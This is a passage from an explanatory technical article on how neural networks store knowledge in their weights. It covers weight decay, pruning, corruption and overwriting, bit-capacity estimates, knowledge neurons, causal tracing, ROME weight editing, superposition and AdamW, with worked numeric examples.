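# Weight decay, pruning and stored knowledge in neural networks

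## Weights, weight decay and pruning: the basics

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable values called weights. Training sets these weights, and whatever the network has learned, from the rules of grammar to the author of *A Room of One's Own*, is stored in them. Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Pruning means setting chosen weights to zero or deleting them, usually after training, to save memory or computing time or to make the network easier to study. Both can change what the network is able to do, and neither produces a record of what changed.

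*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a parameter as a single real number learned in training. Strictly, parameters include weights and biases (constants that a layer adds to its result), but many recent language models have no biases, and most people use "weight" and "parameter" interchangeably. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 37 tokens per parameter.

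### A layer and a training step

A layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A layer with three inputs and one output has three weights. If the inputs are 1, 1 and 6 and the weights are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.05, the output is 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. A layer with more outputs has a separate column of weights for each. Side by side, the columns form a matrix $W$, and the layer computes $y = xW$. Most networks also apply a simple non-linear function between layers, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without it, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix.

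Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Suppose the right answer is 1.0 and the loss is half the square of the error, where the error is the output minus the right answer. The error is −0.3, so the loss is ½ × (−0.3)² = 0.045. The gradient gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Here it is the error times the input, or −0.3, −0.3 and −1.8. A gradient step moves each weight slightly in the opposite direction, and the learning rate sets how far. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights become 0.803, −0.397 and 0.068, the output rises to 0.814 and the loss falls to 0.017. After another dozen steps the output reaches 1.00, and the weights, rounded to one decimal place, are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.1. Most of the change was in the weight on the large input.

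A language model learns in the same way but with a different loss. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Jurafsky and Martin compare training to a guessing game in which every wrong guess leads to a small correction of the weights.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text and passes it through a stack of layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer has two main parts, a block of attention heads and a feed-forward block, and both add their results to the stream.

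Attention heads move information between positions. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) states the difference plainly: a head draws on the current position and all earlier ones, while a feed-forward block works on the current position alone. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

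$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are weight matrices that determine what the head copies and in what form. Two further matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, produce the numbers $a_{i,j}$, which determine how much each position counts. The field calls these numbers "attention weights", which is unfortunate, because they are not weights in the ordinary sense. The network computes them afresh for every text.

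The feed-forward block computes $g(xW_{in})W_{out}$, where $g$ is the non-linear function. Each neuron corresponds to one column of $W_{in}$ and one row of $W_{out}$. The column acts as a pattern detector, and the better the incoming vector matches it, the more of the row the neuron adds to the stream. Some researchers therefore treat the block as a memory, with columns as keys and rows as stored values. Pruning a neuron deletes its column and row, and pruning a head deletes its share of the four attention matrices.

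Because everything goes into one shared stream, a vector added in an early layer remains available to every later one. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) uses this fact to trace how parts combine. It also means that damage to an early layer can affect much later ones. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated things, so deleting one part may disturb several abilities at once.

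### Pretraining, fine-tuning and perplexity

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Learning to complete sentences like "The square root of 4 is" teaches it some arithmetic. Fine-tuning trains the same model further on a narrower set of data, such as instructions paired with good responses. Jurafsky and Martin list three stages after pretraining in a current language model: instruction tuning, then training on human preferences between pairs of answers, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced.

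Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token before seeing it. In the textbook's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all" and then 0.77 to "the". Over those two tokens its perplexity is 1.72. If a pruned copy gave the same two words 0.22 and 0.40, its perplexity would be 3.37, as though it were choosing among a little over three equally likely words each time.

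Perplexity is easy to compute, and almost every study of pruning reports it, but because it averages over all tokens, it can hide the loss of a rarely tested fact. Suppose one token in ten thousand tests a particular fact, and pruning cuts the model's probability on that token from 0.5 to 0.0005. For practical purposes the model has lost the fact, yet perplexity has risen by only 0.07%.

### Activations, features, probes and ablation

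An activation, such as the 0.7 in the worked example, is a number the network computes for a particular input. Weights stay fixed when someone runs a finished model, whereas activations change with each input.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, though Ferrando and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on a definition and that some researchers want to include properties no human would recognise. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features more narrowly, as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding "France" gives a vector close to "Paris", so the difference between a capital and its country behaves like a direction meaning "capital of". Features need not correspond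 to single neurons, and there may be more features than dimensions, in which case they overlap (superposition).

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether activations contain some piece of information. To probe for sentiment, one runs the model on positive and negative sentences, records the activations at one layer, trains the classifier to separate the two groups and scores it on sentences held back from training. A high score is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. The probe may have learned the task by itself, and one check is to retrain it on shuffled labels and see whether it still does well. Even a sound probe shows only that the activations correlate with the label, not that the network uses the information. Ferrando and colleagues also describe better evidence for sentiment, from an experiment in which researchers subtracted a multiple of the sentiment direction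 from the residual stream and the model generated text of the opposite sentiment.

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what it contributes, for example silencing one attention head and checking whether the model still completes a sentence correctly. The result depends on what value replaces the original. The earlier trained layer, with weights 0.8, −0.4 and 0.1, outputs 1.0 for the inputs 1, 1 and 6. Replacing the 6 with zero (zero ablation) lowers the output to 0.4. If that input averages 5 over many texts, replacing it with 5 (mean ablation) gives 0.9. Most of the drop under zero ablation therefore comes from the input's usual level, and only a little from this particular text. Zero ablation can also push a network into a state that no real text would produce, in which case the resulting failure is weak evidence about how the network normally works.

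Ablation can also understate a part's role, because performance may drop only slightly if later parts make up for the missing one. Early studies removed a large fraction of the attention heads from some language models with little harm to performance on the tasks they measured. Those results are useful for making models smaller, but the removed heads may still matter for other tasks.

### Four things that can happen to a weight

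Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks each weight alongside the gradient step. It applies only during training, so a finished model's weights do not deteriorate with age or use. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) write the rule as multiplying each weight by one minus the learning rate times the decay strength. In their experiments, weight decay improved the models, reducing test error in image classifiers and training loss in language models.

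With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay strength of 0.1, the multiplier is 0.999, so applying decay once to the trained layer lowers its output from 1.0 to 0.999. The output is now below the target, so the next gradient step raises it. After ten thousand steps on this single example, the two effects balance, with weights of about 0.026, 0.026 and 0.157 and an output of 0.997. The layer still gives nearly the right answer, even though the 0.8 weight is now close to zero and the 0.1 weight has grown by more than half. But its output for the inputs 1, 0, 0, which were never in the training data, has fallen from 0.8 to 0.03. Real training data contains many more examples, which maintain far more of the weights, but decay still removes, on a larger scale, whatever the training data does not keep reinforcing.

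Pruning deliberately removes particular weights. Removing the 0.1 weight, the smallest of the three, lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.4. Removing the −0.4 weight instead would raise it only to 1.4. The 0.1 weight has the larger effect because it multiplies a larger input, so many pruning methods take into account the inputs as well as the weights. Further training can repair some of the loss. If the 0.1 weight is held at zero and training continues on the same example, the other two weights move to 1.1 and −0.1 and the output returns to 1.0.

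Corruption is an unwanted change to the stored numbers. Engineers often round weights to save memory, but they do not choose the individual errors. Rounding to the nearest quarter turns the three weights into 0.75, −0.5 and 0, and the output falls to 0.25. A little random noise might change the weights to 0.83, −0.44 and 0.12, giving an output of 1.11. Hardware faults can cause larger errors. Flipping the bit that stores the sign turns 0.8 into −0.8 and the output into −0.6. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.8 into roughly 2.7 × 10³⁸, which overwhelms all later calculations.

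Later training overwrites earlier learning. Suppose someone fine-tunes the original layer on one new example, with inputs 1, 0, 1 and a target of 0.5. The layer's output for this example starts at 0.9, and training lowers it to 0.5 by reducing two weights by 0.2 each. The new weights are 0.6, −0.4 and −0.1. The layer now returns −0.4 for the old inputs 1, 1 and 6, even though the new data didn't include that case.

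| What happened | Weights afterwards | Output for inputs 1, 1, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the trained layer | 0.8, −0.4, 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weight decay, one step | 0.7992, −0.3996, 0.0999 | 0.999 |
| Weight decay with continued training, 10,000 steps | 0.0262, 0.0262, 0.1575 | 0.997 |
| Pruning the smallest weight | 0.8, −0.4, 0 | 0.4 |
| Corruption: rounding to quarters | 0.75, −0.5, 0 | 0.25 |
| Corruption: random noise | 0.83, −0.44, 0.12 | 1.11 |
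| Corruption: one flipped sign bit | −0.8, −0.4, 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Overwriting by later training | 0.6, −0.4, −0.1 | −0.4 |

The weights alone do not always show why a network lost an ability. The pruned layer and the rounded layer both end up with a zero. The overwritten layer looks normal, with no zeros or extreme values, and only a comparison with an earlier copy would show the change. The US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, distinguishes pretrained weights, weights from intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) and fine-tuned weights. Anyone who may later need to explain a lost ability should keep all three.

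### The order of work

The first step is to measure what the network can do, because later losses can't be identified without that record. Training comes next, including the choice of how strongly to apply weight decay, which shapes the weights that pruning will later rank. Pruning and any retraining it needs follow, and then tests that repeat the original measurements and add unusual inputs and safety checks. Detailed interpretation of the final network is best left until last, because an explanation applies to the weights examined, and further pruning or fine-tuning can make it out of date.

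## Measuring how much a network knows and where it is stored

Researchers can estimate in bits how much a network knows, and the two best-known estimates differ by less than a factor of two. Finding the weights that hold one particular fact is harder. Existing methods give repeatable results, but researchers disagree about whether those results show where the fact is stored.

### Counting bits with invented biographies

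One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so naming one city out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Scores on ordinary tests do not convert into bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) cite two of Meta's LLaMA models. The model with 70 billion weights scored 63.6% on a test of world knowledge, and the one with 7 billion scored 48.9%. The larger model's score is 1.3 times the smaller's, but the ratio of the knowledge they hold could differ, because nobody knows how many facts the training data contained or how the test sampled them.

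The data is therefore invented. For each person, a program draws a name from 160 million possibilities, picks a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and pronoun at random, and uses sentence templates to turn these into a short biography. Because the program chooses the employer and university independently, a model cannot work out one from the other and has to store both. Each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information, excluding the name.

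They then trained models from scratch until each fact had come up 1,000 times, usually in different wordings, and measured the loss on the name and attribute tokens alone. (Stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance" contain no knowledge, so averaging over every token would distort the count.) The number of bits per weight is

$$R = \frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

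where $N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ the 160 million possible names, $S_0$ the roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations of attributes, and $P$ the number of weights. The average loss on a name is $p_1$, and $p_2$ is the average loss on a person's attributes, added up over all of them. A model that knows every attribute has $p_2 = 0$ and gets the full 47.6 bits per person. A model that guesses blindly has $e^{p_2} = S_0$ and gets nothing. If it knows everything except that it always hesitates equally between two employers, it loses exactly one bit per person. With a million people, knowing which names exist adds another 7.3 bits each, so the whole set comes to about 55 million bits, and a network that held it all in 27 million weights would score 2.

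Across models from 1 million to 500 million weights, the best networks of each size stored at least 2 bits of knowledge per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. For facts that appeared only 100 times in training, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight. When the training data contained seven junk tokens for every useful one, capacity fell by a further factor of 20 for facts seen 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts seen 1,000 times. In mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token, capacity depended far more on the total number of weights than on the number in use. A model with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity while using 8.8% of its weights at a time.

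### The estimate from random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models not on language but on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each string 704 bits. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode each string using the model, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. If that probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, encoding the string takes 100 bits instead of 704, so the model has memorised the other 604. They added up the memorised bits over all strings, enlarged the training set until the total stopped rising, and took the maximum as the model's capacity.

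Models trained with 16-bit numbers stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight, and those trained with 32-bit numbers stored 3.83. Morris and colleagues give 3.6 as their main figure. Doubling the number of bits in each weight increased storage by only 9%, so most of the extra bits did not help the model store more. They treat all of these figures as lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights.

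A model with 7 billion weights would store 14 billion bits (1.75 gigabytes) at 2 bits per weight, or about 25 billion bits (3.15 gigabytes) at 3.6 bits per weight. Both totals are extrapolations from much smaller models. The weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li say that 14 billion bits exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, but their figure for those texts is a rough guess.

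Neither paper isolates the cause of the gap, but most of the differences in set-up would favour a higher figure for random strings. Random strings contain only material to store, and every token counts towards the measured total. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentence structure, which uses weights but adds nothing to the total, and it has to produce a person's employer however the text is worded. Training length differs too. A million training steps of 2,048 strings each would show every string in a set of 100,000 about 20,000 times, whereas each biography was shown 1,000 times. Morris and colleagues mistakenly describe the older figure as an estimate "via quantization", meaning the rounding of weights to fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from losses. They tested rounding separately and found that 8-bit weights kept essentially all the knowledge and 4-bit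 weights less than half.

Later measurements also vary with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the random-data method to random labels and finds 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed, and says even this may be too low. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4. For planning, 2 seems the safer number because it refers to facts a model can retrieve by name, and the figure will be lower for rare facts.

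Capacity limits how much a model can memorise, but a model that has reached that limit may still improve. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When the training data exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less of each passage and predicted new text better, because they had begun to learn general patterns instead.

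### Testing a model that already exists

Counting the bits a network stores requires training data whose information content is known, and no one has that for a commercial or open model trained on the web. The practical substitute is to test the model on a fixed list of factual prompts with known answers before and after pruning.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models on their recall of six kinds of fact, such as capitals, official languages and book authors. Recall rose with size in every model family. The Pythia models went from 13% correct at 160 million weights to 53% at 12 billion, and the base versions of Qwen3 went from 28% at 0.6 billion to 64% at 14 billion. Recall also varied widely between kinds of fact. Pythia models up to 2.8 billion weights recalled none of the book authors, while models above 1.4 billion got at least 85% of capitals and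 official languages.

The same study shows how easily such a test can mislead. Its main experiment puts a false statement before the question, for instance that the capital of Poland is London, and records whether the model gives the memorised answer or the false one. Rewording the question changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points (the abstract says 80). Fine-tuning lowered the share by 13 points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3. A model that stops giving a memorised answer may therefore have lost the fact, or it may just rely more on its prompt.

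The remedy is to question the model in several wordings, without any contradictory text, and to record both the probability of the full correct answer and whether that answer ranked first. Repeated measurement is especially helpful for damaged models. *Linger and Lose* (2026) repeats the biography count at five levels of numerical precision. In runs where knowledge collapsed, the measured capacity fluctuated between low and partial levels from one check to the next.

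### Feed-forward blocks as memories

Feed-forward blocks make up about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, so they are the obvious place to look for facts. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) supplied the main evidence for interpreting these blocks as memories. In this interpretation, each neuron has a key that detects a pattern and a value that the neuron then adds to the residual stream.

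"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined 160 randomly chosen keys out of the 65,536 in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Human annotators saw at least one pattern in the texts for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. In general, keys in the lower layers responded to surface patterns, such as a shared last word, while those in the upper layers responded to topics.

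A value can be read by converting it into a ranking of possible next words. In the lower ten layers, the top word almost never matched the word that followed the key's strongest example. In the upper layers it matched up to 3.5% of the time, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most values still did not simply contain the next word. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual memory in it. This suggests that the block makes predictions by combining many memories rather than by looking up one entry per fact.

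*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adopts the same view and argues that these memories are almost as interpretable as the features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to split activations into parts that people can understand.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to find the neurons behind single facts. They used BERT, an early model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a gap. Their score for a neuron with normal activation $\bar{w}$ is

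$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

where $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. In practice they turned the neuron up from zero to its normal activation in 20 steps and added up how strongly the answer depended on it along the way. A neuron passed if it scored at least a fifth of the highest score for that prompt, and if it did so for most of several differently worded prompts about the same fact. The second condition removes neurons that respond to a particular phrasing.

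This left about four neurons per fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 neurons on average, while two facts of different kinds shared almost none. Setting the neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. Dai and colleagues also changed the neurons' outgoing weights to make the model give a different answer. The new answer became the model's top prediction 34% of the time, compared with 0% when they changed the same number of random neurons.

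These neurons clearly influence the answer, but the evidence that they contain the fact is weaker. A 29% fall takes a probability of 0.5 to about 0.36, which would often still leave the right answer ranked first. Much of the fact must therefore come from elsewhere. The number four also depends partly on the method, because the researchers adjusted their threshold until the average was between two and five.

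Four BERT neurons have far more capacity than one fact needs. Each has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, so together they have more than 6,000. At 2 bits per weight, they could hold over 12,000 bits, while picking a capital from 200 cities takes 7.6 bits. The comparison is rough because Allen-Zhu and Li measured the 2-bit figure in a different kind of model, but these neurons probably hold a great deal besides one fact.

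### Causal tracing and weight editing

Causal tracing looks for the activations through which a fact passes on its way to the answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and they save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
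3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the network continue from there.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of these effects.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from feed-forward blocks, which recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt were also important, and attention played a larger role there. Meng and colleagues concluded that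 middle feed-forward blocks recall properties of the subject after the model has processed its full name, and that attention later copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt.

To test this they changed the weights. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix of one feed-forward block as a memory $W$ that turns a key into a value. (They write vectors as columns, so the value is $Wk$.) The key $k_*$ is the block's average internal activation at the end of the subject's name, taken over a number of short random lead-ins. The value $v_*$ comes from an optimisation, which looks for a vector that makes the model give the new answer, say "Paris", while changing as little as possible what it predicts after "The Space Needle is a". The edit is then a single formula:

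$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ records which keys tend to occur in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, so the outputs for keys that resemble $k_*$ change too.

On 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the required answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited sentence is poor evidence that the edit was made where the fact is stored.

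### The dispute over location

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly, and edited each one at several layers. Tracing placed many of the facts well outside the layers that people normally edit, but editing those layers still worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit.

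Edits scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left too little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also repeated the experiment with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. There the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, about 59% on average across all conditions, and tracing still added no more than 3.2 points.

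Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. If so, a fact may be stored in one layer, yet editing another may work equally well. Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation but see a problem with it. They cite a finding that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so a layer's position ought to matter. Meng and colleagues cite the opposite finding, and their conjecture partly depends on which is right.

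The more convincing reply is that tracing shows where information about the subject appears in the activations during one run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the output. Since every block adds to the same residual stream, a large enough addition in one layer can override what several others have contributed. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing has been useful, particularly in drawing attention to the last token of the subject, but their result rules out using a trace to choose which layer to edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites this result as one reason for trying edits across many layers of Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention.

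Traces also depend on the prompt's wording. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20 for three different prompts. Rephrasing a question might change the path by which the model reaches the answer, but it would not move the site where the fact is stored.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, question whether these methods locate facts at all. Using Dai's method, they found one BERT neuron shared by "this" and "that", and another shared by "these" and "those", so the method finds neurons for grammar as readily as for facts. Edited models also did badly on tests of whether an edit carried over to its obvious consequences. For example, a model edited to say that Canada's capital is Rome should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada, and one that says dentists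 treat toothache should also say they treat tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks store patterns of word use, which should not be called "knowledge". The tests are a good standard for any edit, whether or not one accepts that conclusion.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models with no feed-forward blocks. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the attention layers in these models stored as many bits per weight as models with feed-forward blocks did. After 100 exposures, their capacity was lower by a factor of more than 1.5. Feed-forward blocks seem to learn facts faster, but a network can store facts without them.

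### Tracing newer kinds of model

Recent work has extended tracing from models that write left to right to masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens and can use the text on both sides. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares four models and finds the same two sites in all of them: feed-forward blocks in the early to middle layers at the end of the subject, and attention in the upper layers at the answer. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) places the lookup in early feed-forward blocks of LLaDA-8B, after attention in the first layer has gathered the relevant information, and repeats the finding on Dream-7B. Using different methods, Fouilhé and colleagues could clearly distinguish memorised answers from answers taken from the prompt only in the second half of the network, in every model family they tested.

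The broad route from subject to answer has been confirmed across several designs, at least in models of moderate size, but which weights hold which fact remains an open question. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) states one side of the argument in its title. If a fact is redundant in this way, methods that test one part at a time will understate each part's role, so *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) restores a small group of parts together. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) adapts causal tracing to mixture-of-experts models and scores each restored part by how far it moves the model towards the true answer and away from a chosen false one.

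### Superposition: more features than dimensions

Superposition gives a geometrical reason why facts are so hard to pin to particular weights. Suppose a network has three features to represent and only two dimensions. It can point them 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \quad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866)$$

The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which here is −0.5 for every pair. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. When only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero, it gets the correct feature values of 1, 0 and 0.

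When the first two features are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.866) and the readings become 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Both features still show up, but at half strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel and the activation is zero. Superposition therefore works when few features are active at once. This suits facts well because a sentence usually involves only a few of them. A sentence about the Space Needle, for example, rarely involves Kuwait or dentistry.

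If pruning deleted the first of the two dimensions, the first feature would disappear completely, and the readings of the second and third would each drop from 1 to 0.75. The deletion would affect all three features because they share that dimension.

Real networks have thousands of dimensions, which makes the overlaps much smaller. To see by how much, take two random directions in $d$ dimensions, each of length 1, and turn the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The overlap is then just the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The typical overlap is the square root of that:

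$$\text{typical overlap} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016. If 100 other features are active at random, their overlaps partly cancel, so the typical disturbance is 10 times that, or 0.16, which is still small compared with a reading of 1. The number of directions that fit within a fixed small overlap grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network has room for far more features than dimensions.

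The same geometry lets one matrix hold many facts. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a matrix built as a sum of associations, which in simplified form is

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

Multiplying $W$ by one key returns that key's value, plus some of every other value in proportion to how much the keys overlap. This extra part is small if the keys are nearly at right angles. The weight in row $a$ and column $b$ is the sum, over all the facts, of entry $a$ of the value times entry $b$ of the key, so every fact contributes to it. "Two bits per weight" is therefore an average over the whole network, not an amount that each weight stores separately.

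Superposition also explains much of the earlier evidence. Removing a handful of neurons weakens a fact without erasing it, because the remaining neurons still contribute to the sum that stores it. Editing one fact also changes others in proportion to how much their keys overlap, a side effect that ROME's matrix $C$ is meant to limit. Weight decay can change the amount of superposition, as can training a network with few connections to make its circuits easier to follow.

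### What each tool shows

In a hypothetical network, part A recognises "Ireland", part B turns "Ireland" plus "capital" into "Dublin", and part C copies the result to the output. Only B holds the fact, but a probe will find "Dublin" in the activations after both B and C. A flexible enough probe might also find it after A, because the probe can learn the list of capitals itself. Ablating any of the three parts stops the network from giving the answer, but if there is a second copy of B, ablating the first may change nothing.

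| Tool | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The information is present in these activations | Whether the network uses it, and which weights put it there |
| Ablation | The network needs this part for this answer | Whether the part stores the fact or only passes it on |
| Causal tracing | Restoring this activation brings back some of the answer | Which weights to change |
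| Weight editing | Changing these weights can change the answer | Whether the old fact was there |

A probe or an ablation alone can't show where a network stores a fact, but control questions help narrow down the location. If A fails, every answer about Ireland should suffer, including those about its language and currency. If C fails, answers about all subjects should suffer. Only damage to B should impair answers about capitals and leave other answers intact. A sound test involves ablating the suspected part, checking related and unrelated facts in several wordings, and repeating the procedure on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. If other parts may hold a copy, the test also involves ablating them together. Anyone who wants to remove a fact needs even stronger evidence, because a network that fails to produce it under one wording may still produce it under another.

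## Setting weight decay during training

Engineers choose the strength of weight decay before training starts, and many use 0.1 by habit. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) lists three large open models, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose developers all used about 0.1, although the largest model has more than four times as many weights as the smallest. The best value depends on the learning rate, the amount of training data and the batch size (the number of tokens the network processes before each update), and there is now a formula for calculating it. Using the best value instead of 0.1 often helps only a little, but decay that is much too strong can disrupt training.

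### The penalty and AdamW

The older form of weight decay adds a penalty to the loss. If $L$ is the ordinary loss, $w$ the list of weights and $\lambda$ the decay strength, training minimises

$$L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The penalty's gradient for each weight is $\lambda$ times that weight. With $g$ for the gradient of $L$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a training step becomes

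$$w \leftarrow w - \eta(g + \lambda w) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta g$$

Under plain gradient descent, penalising squared weights is the same as shrinking every weight by a fixed proportion and taking the usual step.

The two come apart under Adam, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of the squared gradient, and it moves the weight by $\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$. A tiny added constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero. If the gradient includes the penalty, Adam rescales the penalty as well. AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter introduced, keeps the decay outside the rescaling:

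$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

The field calls this decoupled weight decay.

Suppose two weights start at 1, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay strength of 0.01. The first weight's gradient alternates between +10 and −10, and the second's between +0.1 and −0.1. These gradients cancel out over time, so any lasting change comes from decay. The penalty adds 0.01 to both gradients. Adam divides this added 0.01 by about 10 for the first weight and about 0.1 for the second, so the first shrinks by 0.00001 per step and the second by 0.001. AdamW shrinks both by 0.0001 per step.

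| Rule | First weight after 1,000 steps | Second weight after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with a penalty | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| AdamW | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With Adam, the penalty shrinks weights with large gradients very little and those with small gradients the most, which may include weights that matter only for rare inputs. AdamW shrinks both at the same rate. The decay strength is therefore of little use unless the reader also knows the optimiser.

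### Overfitting or training dynamics

Krogh and Hertz proposed the weight decay penalty in 1991 to help networks generalise by limiting overfitting, in which a network fits the quirks of its training examples at the expense of new ones. Apte doubts that this benefit matters much today, because modern training sets contain far more data points than the network has weights.

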